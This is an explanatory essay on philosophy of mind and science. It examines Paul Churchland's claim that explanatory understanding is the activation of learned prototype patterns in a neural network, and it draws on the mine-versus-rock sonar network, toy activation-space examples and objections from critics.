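# Is Explanatory Understanding a Pattern of Activation in the Brain?

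## What does it mean to say that understanding is a pattern of activation?

Explanatory understanding is grasping why something is so or how something works, rather than only knowing that it is so. Philosophers of science have mostly asked what makes an explanation good. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1989) asked what happens in a person who understands. He answered that the person's brain activates a learned pattern across a great many neurons. On this activation account, explanatory understanding consists in patterns of activity in a suitably trained brain or network.

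Suppose a student has memorised this sentence for a test: "The Moon has phases because we see more or less of its sunlit half as it orbits the Earth". The sentence is correct, and the science teachers' association NSTA gives the same account in its teaching materials. But if her teacher asks whether the Earth's shadow has something to do with the phases, she says it probably does. This is the most common mistake on the subject, and according to *Learning about Phases of the Moon and Eclipses*, a guide for teachers, such mistakes resist correction even in adults. The teacher then darkens the room, switches on one lamp, and has her hold a ball at arm's length and turn slowly. The lamp always lights half of the ball, but as she turns she sees a sliver of the lit half, then most of it, then all of it. She also notices that the shadow of her head reaches the ball only when the ball is directly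 opposite the lamp, which is an eclipse and not a phase. She would still write the same sentence on a test, but now she understands why it is true.

### Having an explanation and understanding it

An explanation answers why something is so or how it works. Accurate information is not always an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes a species correctly without explaining how it came to look or behave that way.

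The activation account concerns only explanatory understanding, which is understanding why or how something is the case. It does not cover understanding German, how to play the trumpet, or that a friend may be late. It also does not cover understanding a whole subject, such as politics, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls objectual understanding.

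Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, report that virtually all philosophers accept that someone can memorise an accurate explanation without understanding it, like the student before the lamp. Most of them think such a person lacks certain reasoning abilities, though they disagree about which. Some propose the ability to come up with candidate explanations, and others the ability to judge between them. The most popular proposal is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. After the lamp, the student can work out, rather than guess, that a Moon that shone by its own light would have no phases.

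Philosophers disagree about whether explanatory understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger denies that it is any form of knowledge and holds that its definition must include a separate condition of "grasping". On an older view, a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by coming to know its cause. Grimm traces this view back at least to Aristotle in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. The activation account can be read as an attempt to say in physical terms what grasping is, and it could interest defenders of either view.

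### The view that explanations are arguments

Churchland was writing against a tradition that paid little attention to the person who understands. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing the thing to be explained, and its premises, together called the explanans, state particular conditions and general laws. For example, when a mercury thermometer is dipped into hot water, the mercury first drops, then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it has been put into hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand when heated and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the glass, which warms first, will expand and make room for the mercury to sink, and that the mercury will then warm,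 expand more than the glass, and rise. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements: the conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. The same argument, given before the event, would be a prediction. This is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "involving laws"). Hempel later connected it to understanding by arguing that people understand why something happened when they see that, given the laws and the circumstances, they should have expected it. Critics usually object that some arguments meet the requirements but explain nothing. A falling barometer and a law linking falling barometers to storms together entail that a storm is coming, but the barometer does not explain the storm.

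Churchland objected to the model for a different reason. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's book, McCauley (1993) describes Churchland as turning from the abstract relations between an explanation's sentences to what is involved when somebody has explanatory understanding. That shift might matter because the student could memorise a whole deductive argument as easily as she memorised the sentence, even if the argument explained the phases of the Moon with the positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth as conditions and the straight-line travel of light as a law.

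Hempel and Oppenheim separated the feeling of familiarity that an explanation may bring from understanding in the theoretical sense, which means showing that the phenomenon is a case of some general regularity. They gave the feeling no weight. (Free fall is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains it.) What happened to the student at the lamp does not fit comfortably into either category. It was more than a feeling, since she can now answer questions that she could not answer before, yet no new regularity appeared on the page. Hempel could fairly reply that he was analysing explanations, not offering a theory of what goes on in a student's head. That reply seems right, and it leaves room for such a theory.

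### Neurons, weights and activation space

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses, and sends out electrical spikes of its own at a rate that depends on what it receives. A unit is the counterpart of a neuron in an artificial neural network, and its activity is simply a number. Every connection has a weight, which is its strength. In the simplified picture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* sets out, the total input to a neuron is a weighted sum:

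total input = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₙ × aₙ)

Here each a is the strength of one incoming signal and each w is the weight on that connection. With signals of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 and weights of 2, −1 and 5, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The neuron's new activity depends on this total and on how active it already was. Learning changes the weights, typically in small steps that reduce the errors in the network's output, so the same input produces different activity afterward.

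An activation pattern is the list of activity levels of many neurons or units at one moment. Artificial networks often have an input layer, an output layer, and one or more layers between them, called hidden layers because their units have no direct contact with the outside. If a hidden layer has three units, each pattern across it is a list of three numbers, which defines a point in three-dimensional space. This space is the layer's activation space, and it has one dimension for each unit. The same geometry applies to a layer of a thousand units, whose activation space has a thousand dimensions.

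In this geometry, distance can stand for similarity. Suppose two photographs of one face produce the patterns (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a photograph of a very different face produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The first two points lie about 0.14 apart, while the third lies about 1.17 from the first. As a network learns to sort its inputs, the patterns for things it treats alike gather together, which in effect divides the space into regions. The accuracy of the resulting map depends on the training. Philosophy News, discussing Churchland's example of a network trained on faces, says the map's accuracy depends on whether the training faces are a fair sample of the faces the network will be given later. Churchland's own version of the activation account, the prototype-activation model, identifies understanding with the activation of a pattern typical of such a region.

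Weights persist while an activation pattern lasts only a moment, and this difference matters for any theory of understanding. A sleeping astronomer still understands why the Moon has phases, though presumably no pattern to do with the Moon is active in her brain. According to McCauley, Churchland holds that an organism's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections. So the activation account is most plausible as an account of the moment when a student grasps an explanation, and it needs the weights to account for the ability she keeps afterwards. This is why the words "suitably trained" belong in its definition. They also help to answer the objection that an ability to reason cannot be a momentary list of numbers. The same list in a brain with different weights would lead to other thoughts, or to none, so the ability depends on the weights as well.

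### Revising beliefs or activating patterns

Cognitive scientists treat explaining as a mental activity, often one done without words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives the example of a father who hears a high-pitched wail from the next room and rushes in. He has explained the sound as his daughter's cry, whether or not he put the explanation into words. Cognitive scientists disagree about what this activity is. Some, following artificial intelligence research, have regarded explaining as the revision of beliefs, and understanding as a matter of the resulting beliefs. Others, working in the tradition of neuroscience, have regarded explaining as a neural process, and understanding as a matter of activation patterns in a network.

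The student's progress can be described as a change in her beliefs. She believes that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. One afternoon she sees a half Moon while the Sun is still up, and realizes that the Earth's shadow must point away from the Sun, nowhere near that Moon. Her belief has led her to expect something false, so she replaces it with another. The difficulty with this description is that she had already memorized the right sentence. A defender of belief revision can answer that a correct belief is not enough if she also holds an incompatible one, and that understanding requires all her beliefs to cohere. That is a reasonable answer, but the defender must then explain what coherence is in a mind that never lists its beliefs.

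The activation-pattern account fits the father's case better, and it also fits infants and animals, who have no sentences to revise. McCauley adds that it fits how suddenly understanding often comes, since a network settles into a pattern without searching a list of stored statements. It fits less well with the part of understanding that consists of giving reasons, step by step, to someone who doubts them.

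One intermediate position, which its proponents call mental models, involves both activation and something very like a change of belief. The system holds rules such as "if it is small, hops and chirps, it is a squirrel", and the current input activates some of them. When the supposed squirrel flies away, the failed expectation makes the system move down to a more specific rule and reclassify the animal as a bird.

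The depth of the division depends on whether beliefs could themselves be patterns of activation. Churchland was for a long time the best-known advocate of eliminative materialism, the thesis that a mature neuroscience will discard beliefs and desires as chemistry discarded phlogiston. If that is correct, there are no beliefs to revise. A rival suggestion, which McCauley attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is that a network might merely implement a system of sentence-like representations, much as circuits implement a program. In that case, belief revision would correctly describe what the activations are doing at a higher level. McCauley thinks this suggestion underrates networks, which, among other things, keep working after minor damage, though a little less well. But he also notes that Churchland came to allow that beliefs and desires might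 be "smoothly reduced" to computational structures in the brain. The activation account can be true even if eliminative materialism is false.

### Correlation, realisation and identity

"Understanding is a pattern of activation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest claim, that of correlation, is that when people understand something, their brains show patterns that are absent when they do not. To test it, a researcher could record the student's brain activity as she reads her sentence before and after the lesson, then try to tell from the recordings alone which was which. (Predicting a mental state from an activation pattern is known as decoding.) The researcher would need to control for other differences, because after the lesson the student may also be more confident or may be picturing a lamp. Success would not settle much about the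 nature of understanding, since even someone who believed in an immaterial soul could accept that changes in the soul are accompanied by changes in the brain.

Correlations can still help researchers choose between theories. Khalifa and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment on syllogisms, some about meaningful subjects and some purely formal. People performed similarly on both, but the formal problems engaged spatial regions in the right hemisphere, while the meaningful ones engaged a network in the left hemisphere that includes language areas. This counted against the theory that all such reasoning uses the same spatial machinery, although that theory's supporters dispute the interpretation. Researchers could not have distinguished the theories by people's answers alone, just as they could not distinguish two students who recite the same sentence by their words alone.

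Realisation is a stronger relation. If a pattern realises understanding, the understanding depends on that pattern, but a different pattern could have produced it too, just as a melody could be played on another instrument. To establish dependence, researchers have to change the pattern and see what follows, because recordings alone cannot show it. If disrupting the pattern left the student able to recite the sentence but unable to say what a self-luminous Moon would look like, that would be good evidence that her understanding depended on it. Researchers can set the activations of an artificial network directly, which is far harder to do in a person. Establishing realisation also requires evidence that different patterns can support the same understanding. In the 1970s, functionalist philosophers, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, took this possibility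 as a reason to study the mind without much attention to the brain.

The identity claim is stronger still. On this view, the student's understanding is nothing more than the pattern, just as visible light is nothing more than electromagnetic radiation within a certain range of wavelengths. Churchland leans towards this view when he writes of "explanatory understanding (that is, an activated prototype vector)", where a vector is an ordered list of numbers. Such claims have a mixed history. In the 1950s, philosophers' standard example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, but these fibres turned out to be involved in only one aspect of how the body transmits pain.

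Brain recordings can't show whether understanding is identical to a pattern of activation or only perfectly correlated with it, because the recordings would be the same in both cases. McCauley thinks scientists should judge a proposed identity by the research it makes possible, and he uses colour as an example. If the experience of a colour is a pattern of neural activation, then two colours that look more like each other than like a third should have patterns that are closer to each other than to the third's. In Churchland's account of colour vision, they do. The equivalent for understanding would be a finding that explanations people grasp in similar ways, perhaps those of the phases of the Moon and of Venus, have neighbouring patterns, and that the distances between patterns predict which explanations people confuse. Finding that two people share an understanding but have different patterns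 would count against identity, unless its defender is willing to identify understanding with something coarser than the exact list of activation levels.

### What understanding is, and what an activation-level description explains

Suppose the identity claim is true, and a scientist has a complete and correct record, billions of numbers long, of the student's brain at the moment she understood why the Moon has phases. The scientist might still not understand the student, because the record, like the bird guidebook, could be accurate in every detail without helping to explain why the brain does what it does.

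So saying what understanding is doesn't tell us whether a description of a system's activations lets a reader understand that system, or vice versa. Someone who thinks that understanding is a social achievement, or an ability that no momentary state could amount to, may still find that a diagram of a network's activations explains how the network sorts photographs. And if the activation account is right, any understanding the scientist gains is a pattern in her own brain. A list of the student's activations is useful to her only if reading it can produce that pattern, which seems unlikely for billions of unsorted numbers.

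Churchland himself saw that different levels of description explain different things. In the passages McCauley quotes, he holds that knowing how a network divides its activation space may be enough to predict its behaviour in the short term, but that predicting or explaining how those divisions will shift with experience requires knowing the weights. He also holds that people behave alike because their activation spaces are divided alike, even where their weights are quite different, so a description of the weights alone would miss what they have in common.

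The same difficulty arises for artificial networks, even though their builders can inspect every number in them. In *Prediction vs. Understanding*, Chirimuuta asks whether even expert users and model builders can know what happens between the input and output of a complex trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that they can, and study a network's weights and activations to work out how its parts produce its behaviour.

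## How could grasping an explanation be the activation of a prototype?

Churchland drew his model of understanding from artificial networks so small that their builders could print out every weight. In the 1980s, Paul Gorman, who worked for an aerospace company, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski trained one of these networks to tell the sonar echo of a mine from that of a rock. Although the network never explained anything to anyone, Churchland thought that its internal response to an echo was the same kind of event, on a tiny scale, as what happens in an astronomer who grasps why Jupiter has stripes.

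### Sorting mines from rocks

The notes that accompany the data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, describe the set-up. Gorman and Sejnowski had 111 echoes from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, and 97 from a roughly cylindrical rock. Each echo was represented by 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band. The network had 60 input units to receive these numbers and two output units, one for "mine" and one for "rock". The researchers put a hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units between the input and output units. For comparison, they also trained a network with no hidden layer.

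The network's weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and +0.3, so its first outputs were worthless. For each echo in the training set, a procedure called back-propagation compared the network's output with the right answer, calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted each weight slightly to reduce the error. The researchers went through the whole training set 300 times. They never specified which features of an echo distinguish metal from stone.

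They then tested the network on echoes that were not in the training set. In one series of experiments, they split the echoes at random, trained the network on twelve-thirteenths of them and tested it on the rest. The results were uneven, probably because some test echoes came from angles that the training set barely covered. In a second series, they grouped similar echoes and then divided each group between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each.

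| Hidden units | Training echoes right (balanced split) | New echoes right (balanced split) | New echoes right (random splits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| 24 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 84.5% |

Three trained listeners judged 100 echoes each and got between 88% and 97% right, though they may have heard details that the 60 numbers leave out. The best networks were about as accurate as the weakest listener. Without a hidden layer, the network could not learn its training set properly, and adding just two hidden units improved its performance considerably.

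In *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of Churchland's view of theories, 藤原 (2022) reports that Churchland pointed out that training had divided the hidden layer's activation space into two regions, one for mines and one for rocks, and that each region contained a smaller area where the typical cases fell. Churchland calls a pattern in one of these areas a prototype vector. The areas formed without anyone designing them because, as McCauley explains, training settles on whatever dimensions let the network respond uniformly to varied examples with the fewest errors. Typical mines then produce nearly the same pattern, and strange or half-buried ones produce patterns at various distances from it.

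The word "prototype" comes from psychology. In an experiment of 1975 that 藤原 describes, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had one group of people list the features of various members of a category and another group judge how typical each member was. The members that people found most typical were the ones that shared the most features with the rest. Churchland gave this typicality a location in activation space. He did not require a pattern to hit the exact centre of the typical area, and he allowed that a network might never have met an example that did. (People sometimes classify a category's central pattern more accurately than the examples from which they learned the category, even when the central pattern is new to them.)

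### Filling in what the input leaves out

A hidden layer with two units is enough to show the next step, because its activation space fits on a sheet of paper. Suppose a network has learned to sort things glimpsed in long grass. Its prototype for mice is A = (0.9, 0.1), and its prototype for pieces of string is B = (0.2, 0.8). Now something thin and pale trails out from under a bush, and the rest of it is out of sight. From this partial input the weights produce the pattern (0.7, 0.3). The distances to the two prototypes are:

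distance to A = √((0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)²) = √0.08 ≈ 0.28

distance to B = √((0.2 − 0.7)² + (0.8 − 0.3)²) = √0.50 ≈ 0.71

The pattern is much closer to the mouse prototype. What the network "expects" then depends on the later layers. Suppose one output unit has learned to be active for things with feet. It multiplies the first hidden activity by 10 and the second by −10, adds the results and a fixed −1, and squeezes the total x into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a whole mouse, at A, the total is 7 and the unit's activity is 0.999. For string, at B, the total is −7 and the activity is 0.001. For the thing under the bush, the total is 3 and the activity is 0.95, so the unit is almost fully active although no feet are in view. The network "expects" feet only in the sense that its later layers respond to the part nearly as they would to the whole. In a cat, those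 layers might start the movements that catch a mouse.

Churchland calls this vector completion. Recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers or within the same layer, can complete the hidden pattern itself. If each pass moved the pattern half of the remaining distance to A, it would go from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), then to (0.85, 0.15), and after ten passes it would be almost identical to the pattern for a mouse in plain sight.

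The information about feet came from the weights, and so from all the mice in the training set, since it cannot have come from the input. This makes the process look like understanding, but it is also a risk, because the "feet" unit will be just as active if the thing under the bush is a piece of string.

### From a mouse's tail to Jupiter's bands

Churchland uses both the mouse and Jupiter as examples. Jupiter's surface has coloured stripes running parallel to its equator. On his model, someone puzzled by the stripes comes to understand them when the planet activates their prototype of a rotating plastic body, where "plastic" means that the material can flow and change shape. A person who has watched cream swirl in a stirred cup has some idea of how such material behaves when it turns. Once they see Jupiter as a body of this type, they expect it to have stripes, much as they would expect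 something with a mouse's tail to have feet. The prototype also leads them to expect Jupiter to bulge at its equator, which it does.

According to 藤原, Churchland's general claim is that to understand something is to take the puzzling case as an instance of a general type for which the creature already has a detailed and well-informed representation. Churchland therefore holds that perceptual recognition, abduction and explanatory understanding are, in a phrase McCauley quotes, "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it, as a doctor does when diagnosing a rash. Churchland argues that a network does the same thing in all three cases, even though recognition seems immediate, abduction seems to be a piece of reasoning, and understanding seems to be the result of reasoning well. An incomplete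 or puzzling input passes through the learned weights and produces a pattern near a prototype, which makes available much that the input did not contain.

In McCauley's illustration, a biologist at a microscope recognises some squiggles as mitochondrial DNA and, in doing so, also understands why they play no central part in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The example is persuasive, but it depends on what she already knows. A technician who had learned only to pick out mitochondrial DNA by its shape would recognise the same squiggles without understanding anything about meiosis. Churchland can reply that the technician's prototype is a poor one, which is why the definition requires a detailed and well-informed representation. The reply is fair, but it means that the theory explains understanding mostly by the richness of the prototype and rather little by the act of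 recognition. The philosophers William Lycan and William Bechtel later objected that explaining involves more than activating a prototype.

A theory of explanation also has to cover more than naming things, so Churchland's chapter distinguishes several kinds of prototype. Some are clusters of properties that usually occur together, like those of mice. Etiological prototypes are typical causal sequences, such as a spark landing in dry grass and starting a fire. Practical prototypes connect a means with the end it serves, and so explain what a thing is for. Motivational prototypes connect beliefs and desires with the action they lead to. Social-interaction prototypes explain why a person should or should not do something. Superordinate prototypes are the most abstract, and help people understand why a regularity holds.

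Causal prototypes offer a way to avoid the barometer problem that troubled Hempel's model. In the typical sequence, air pressure falls, and then the barometer drops and a storm arrives. A person who has learned that sequence will not take the barometer to explain the storm, even though its drop reliably precedes the storm. But the person must somehow have learned the causal order. If a network were trained only on barometer readings and storms, it would learn that they go together, and a prototype based on that pairing would be as misleading as the argument Hempel's critics objected to.

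### Slow learning, sudden understanding

The model is strongest in explaining how quickly we understand things. The sonar network classifies an echo in two steps, from input layer to hidden layer to output, and would still take two steps if it had trained on a million echoes. Gorman and Sejnowski compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that stores past echoes and gives each new one the label of the stored echo most like it. The classifier was right 82.7% of the time, ahead of the random-split networks with three hidden units or fewer and just behind the larger ones. But it has to search its stored echoes for each new one, so it slows down as it stores more. A doctor who worked this way would become slower at recognising measles with experience. A neuron takes some thousandths of a second to respond, so a brain that identifies a face in a few tenths of a second has time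 for only about a hundred consecutive steps. That is too few to search a long list of sentences about faces item by item, but enough for a signal to cross several layers of neurons working in parallel.

The distinction between weights and activations also explains why we can grasp an explanation suddenly. Weights change slowly, but activation is fast, and a small difference in the input can greatly change the result if the pattern is close to a boundary. In the toy network, a glimpse produces the pattern (0.55, 0.45), which is equally far from the mouse and the string, and the "feet" unit is at exactly 0.5. A slightly better view that moves the pattern to (0.7, 0.3) raises the unit to 0.95. The student who watched the ball in the lamplight had spent years looking at oranges, heads and footballs lit from one side. In those few minutes, the lesson mostly changed which of her existing prototypes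 the Moon activated.

Understanding can also come gradually, as when a mathematician works through a proof for a month and understands a little more of it each day. Churchland could describe the month as a series of small activations, together with some changes in connection weights, but then sudden understanding would no longer be a distinctive prediction of his theory.

Activating a prototype does not require words. A cat that sees a tail and gets ready for a whole mouse is using what it has learned to go beyond what it sees. It is much less clear whether the cat understands *why* there is a tail under the bush. Churchland holds that the cat's achievement differs from an astronomer's in the richness of the prototypes and the range of situations that can activate them. Someone who thinks understanding requires an ability to answer questions will say that the astronomer understands and the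 cat does not.

### Old prototypes in new domains

If learning is slow, the apparent speed of scientific revolutions is hard to explain. Christiaan Huygens, the seventeenth-century Dutch physicist, did not need thousands of corrected examples before he could think of light as a wave. McCauley finds several possible answers in Churchland. Synapses can sometimes change quite quickly in number and size, and even a small change in the weights can redraw the boundaries in activation space. One could also argue that scientific revolutions are less abrupt than they seem, as Paul Thagard later did with historical evidence and computer models. Churchland showed little interest in that argument. He preferred to explain scientific revolutions by conceptual redeployment, in which a person applies a set of prototypes learned in one domain to another.

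Huygens already understood sound well. He knew that it travels through the air as a disturbance, and that two sounds can cross without disrupting each other. On Churchland's account, his thoughts about light came to activate patterns similar to those he used for sound. He could then apply everything he knew about waves to light, including that they can cross without disturbing each other, as beams of light also do. He was considering light in a new context, and his connection weights hardly had to change.

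In a network, context consists of the signals that the hidden layer receives from elsewhere in the brain along with those from the eyes. The sum of all these signals determines where the pattern falls. Suppose that the person looking at the bush has just seen a child fly a kite over it. If the memory adds (−0.4, +0.4) to the pattern, the glimpse that had produced (0.7, 0.3) now produces (0.3, 0.7). This new pattern is 0.14 from the string prototype and 0.85 from the mouse prototype, although neither the weights nor anything under the bush has changed.

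The lesson with the lamp was a modest redeployment of this kind. The student could gain so much without learning a new law because she already knew how half-lit balls look, and the teacher got her to apply that knowledge to the Moon.

Unlike Huygens, though, she had a teacher. McCauley objects that Churchland describes what redeployment achieves but not how anyone manages it. Churchland writes that Huygens supplied the new context "largely by himself", without explaining how. And if some of the context arrives with the input, the network has to separate what it is classifying from the cues for how to classify it. The objection seems right. Light resembles many things, and Isaac Newton redeployed a different set of prototypes when he treated it as a stream of small particles. Redeployment explains how both men could have had their ideas so quickly, but it gives no reason to prefer one idea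 to the other.

### What makes one understanding better than another

Churchland (1989) starts from the common view that the rationality of people's beliefs depends partly on how good the explanations are that those beliefs make possible. He then asks what distinguishes a good explanation from a poor one. The question is especially important for his model because misunderstanding also activates a prototype. Before the lesson, the student thought that the Earth's shadow caused the Moon's phases. She made sense of what she saw through a familiar prototype, a shadow falling across a bright surface. If activating a prototype were enough for understanding, she would already have understood the phases.

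According to McCauley, Churchland's standards are that the activated prototype should be rich, well warranted, correct, and part of the most unified set of thoughts possible. Richness is the amount of information that the prototype carries about its type. The toy network's prototypes consist of two numbers each, while Churchland estimates that a typical prototype in a human brain has at least a hundred million elements. This gives him an unusual defence of reductive explanation, which explains a thing in terms of a lower-level theory, such as heat in terms of moving molecules, against critics who often complain that it strips a phenomenon down. He answers that the lower-level prototype adds detail, so the person ends up with more information than before.

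Warrant depends on how ambiguous the input is. A glimpse that fits the mouse and the string equally well warrants neither interpretation. The student's shadow theory had some warrant while she had noticed the Moon only at night, but lost it the afternoon she saw a half Moon and the Sun in the sky together.

Churchland counts a prototype as correct if it is the best of those currently available. He doesn't also require it to match the facts, and elsewhere he measures knowledge by "the quality of one's continuing performance". This pragmatist view fits a theory of networks well, since a network can only improve its responses and has no separate access to the truth. But it implies that a person with the best available prototype understands correctly even if everyone later abandons that prototype. Many philosophers would prefer to say that such a person only seemed to understand.

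The clearest objection to the shadow theory is its lack of unity. The Earth's shadow explains eclipses of the Moon, but it cannot explain why Venus also shows phases through a telescope, because Venus never comes near that shadow. A believer in the shadow theory would need a separate explanation for Venus, while the prototype of a ball lit from one side explains the phases of both Venus and the Moon.

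### Do networks with more units generalise worse?

Churchland believed that experiments on networks showed why unity matters, apart from people finding it attractive. As McCauley tells it, a network with more hidden units than it needs can handle its training examples with a series of ad hoc solutions, one for this group of echoes and another for that, and never has to find a response that would also work for new ones. It resembles a student who memorises a separate answer to every question in last year's test. A network with fewer units can't do this, so it has to find something that many examples have in common, which is likely to be useful again. If this is right, simple and unified explanations are better because they generalise, and McCauley was impressed that the evidence came from a source no philosopher had been considering.

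The sonar results support the claim only weakly. In the balanced experiments, going from 12 to 24 hidden units raised the score on the training echoes from 99.8% to 100% and lowered the score on new ones from 90.4% to 89.2%, which is the pattern Churchland describes. But the standard deviation of the scores on new echoes across runs was 1.8 percentage points for 12 units and 1.4 for 24, so a drop of 1.2 points could easily be chance. With random splits the drop was 0.2 points. Up to 12 units, every increase in the size of the hidden layer raised the score on new echoes. The network with 12 units also had ample capacity to memorise, with 744 weights (60 × 12 to the hidden layer and 12 × 2 from it) and only 104 training echoes, but it still classified about 90% of new echoes correctly.

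Later work on much larger networks has gone further against him. Churchland's claim matched what statisticians then taught, that a model with too many adjustable numbers will fit the accidents of its data. Machine-learning researchers have since found that this is often true only up to a point. As a network grows, its errors on new cases can fall, then rise around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Large image classifiers can memorise random labels for their training photographs, so they have the capacity for large-scale ad hoc solutions, but the same networks classify new photographs well when they are trained on correct labels.

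Researchers do not fully agree on why very large networks can do well on new cases. A common explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the training data, and that the usual training methods tend to reach the smoother and simpler ones. If so, Churchland was wrong about the number of units but may have been right about unity. A network with a unified solution would do better on new cases than one with a patchwork, whatever its size. The argument is weaker in this form, however, because he could count hidden units before he ran a test, and there is no equally easy way to measure how unified a network's solution is. Calling a solution unified because it generalises would not show that unity helps networks generalise.

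### *Plato's Camera*

Churchland returned to these ideas in the 2012 book *Plato's Camera*. 斎藤's Japanese review, also titled *Plato's Camera*, explains that the eye works like a camera that captures how things are at one moment, while the brain works like a much slower one that captures what stays the same. According to the publisher's summary (Penguin Random House, *Plato's Camera*), the slow picture begins to form at birth and becomes the framework through which a person interprets experience for the rest of her life. The title refers to Plato because he saw that nobody can judge a particular thing without already having general categories to put it in.

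Back-propagation needs a teacher to supply the right answer and a way to send errors backwards through the network, and it is doubtful that brains have either in the required form. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' critical review of *Plato's Camera*, Churchland first explains learning by error correction and then substitutes Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and needs no teacher.

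He also shifts attention from single prototypes to the space that contains them. A theory, he now says, is a whole "sculpted activation-space", and it works like a map. A dot on a map stands for a particular town because of its position among the other dots, and a prototype stands for a particular kind of thing because of its distances from other prototypes. 藤原 mentions spaces for faces, voices and musical instruments, and for the heavenly bodies, which could have either the Earth or the Sun at the centre. (How to tell whether two people have the same map is a difficult question of its own.)

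The later version also handles causal sequences better. It represents a process as a trajectory, a path that the activation pattern follows from one place in the space to another. The earlier version used a single point, and it was never obvious how a point could represent a process that takes time. For the student turning slowly with the ball in her hand, the trajectory might run from the pattern for a dark ball, through those for a sliver and a half-lit ball, to the pattern for a fully lit one, and then back. Understanding the phases would mean having that loop available, so that seeing a half Moon calls up the phases before and after it.

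Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three levels of learning in the book. Slow changes to the weights build the maps. Redeployment then applies an existing map to a new domain. Churchland's main example is Newton's idea that the force that pulls an apple to the ground might also keep the Moon in its orbit. The third level is culture, which only humans have. It includes language, debate, record-keeping and shared standards for judging claims. Through language, a teacher can instruct a child who has never seen a lamp and ball, and other people can correct her when she activates the wrong prototype. Churchland still regards language as a late addition to a process that works without it.

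The reviewers object that some learning is neither slow nor a matter of analogy. A bee can learn where nectar is by watching another bee's dance once. A baboon that overhears a single quarrel can work out that two families in its troop have changed rank. The map also doesn't seem to come entirely from experience. Monkeys that had never seen a face, because their human carers wore masks, could still tell faces apart almost as well as other monkeys. Churchland can accommodate this last result by giving up the claim that learning alone shapes the map, and nothing else in his model seems to depend on that claim.

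Their objection about memory is harder to answer. In Churchland's account, the brain contains lasting maps and passing activations, but much of what people know is neither. The reviewers imagine someone who remembers that three red tomatoes fell on the kitchen floor and smashed. The memory lasts, so it is not a passing activation, and it concerns one event, so it is not part of the general map of tomatoes. It seems to require a lasting link between places in several maps, for colour, vegetables, number and location. The reviewers add that a structure built from parts like this closely resembles a sentence in a language of thought, which Churchland wanted to do without. Everyday explanations constantly draw on such memories. If a visitor asks why there is a stain on the kitchen floor, a rich prototype of tomatoes will help a little, but the person who understands the stain is the one who remembers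 that the tomatoes fell.

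## Is explaining more than recognising a familiar type?

A four-year-old girl has had a fever for six days. Her eyes are red, her lips are cracked, her hands are swollen and she has a rash. An experienced paediatrician looks at her and says that she has Kawasaki disease. He knows that it can damage the arteries that supply the heart, and that an infusion of antibodies greatly lowers that risk. But when her parents ask what causes it, he has to tell them that nobody knows, although doctors have recognised the disease since the 1960s.

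On Churchland's model, someone understands a puzzling case when it activates a detailed prototype that fills in what the case leaves out. The girl's case has activated such a prototype in the paediatrician, but he still can't explain her illness.

He can still explain something, though. Her parents may have blamed the rash on an allergy and the red eyes on a cold. From the diagnosis, they learn that the symptoms belong together and why he wants a scan of her heart. But he can't explain why the illness takes the form it does. Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. "She has a fever because she has Kawasaki disease" is only slightly better, because it connects the fever with the rash.

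### Would a causal prototype be enough?

Churchland can reply that the paediatrician understands measles but only recognises Kawasaki disease because his prototype of Kawasaki disease is the wrong kind. It is only a cluster of symptoms that usually occur together. For measles he also has an etiological prototype, a typical causal sequence in which a virus enters through the airways, multiplies and spreads in the blood, and the immune system's attack on infected cells in the skin produces the rash.

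This seems correct, but Churchland must then give up part of his original claim, that recognition and explanatory understanding are the same kind of achievement. If only some prototypes explain, then an explanation depends on what the prototype represents, and activation is just how it comes to mind. Taylor and Vosgerau (2019) describe how psychologists have had to posit several kinds of mental representation to account for how people categorise and reason, including prototypes, bundles of remembered examples, and structures that resemble small theories. A doctor might recognise a disease with one of these and explain it with another. Churchland could call them all regions or paths in activation space, and perhaps they are, but then calling them prototypes isn't very informative.

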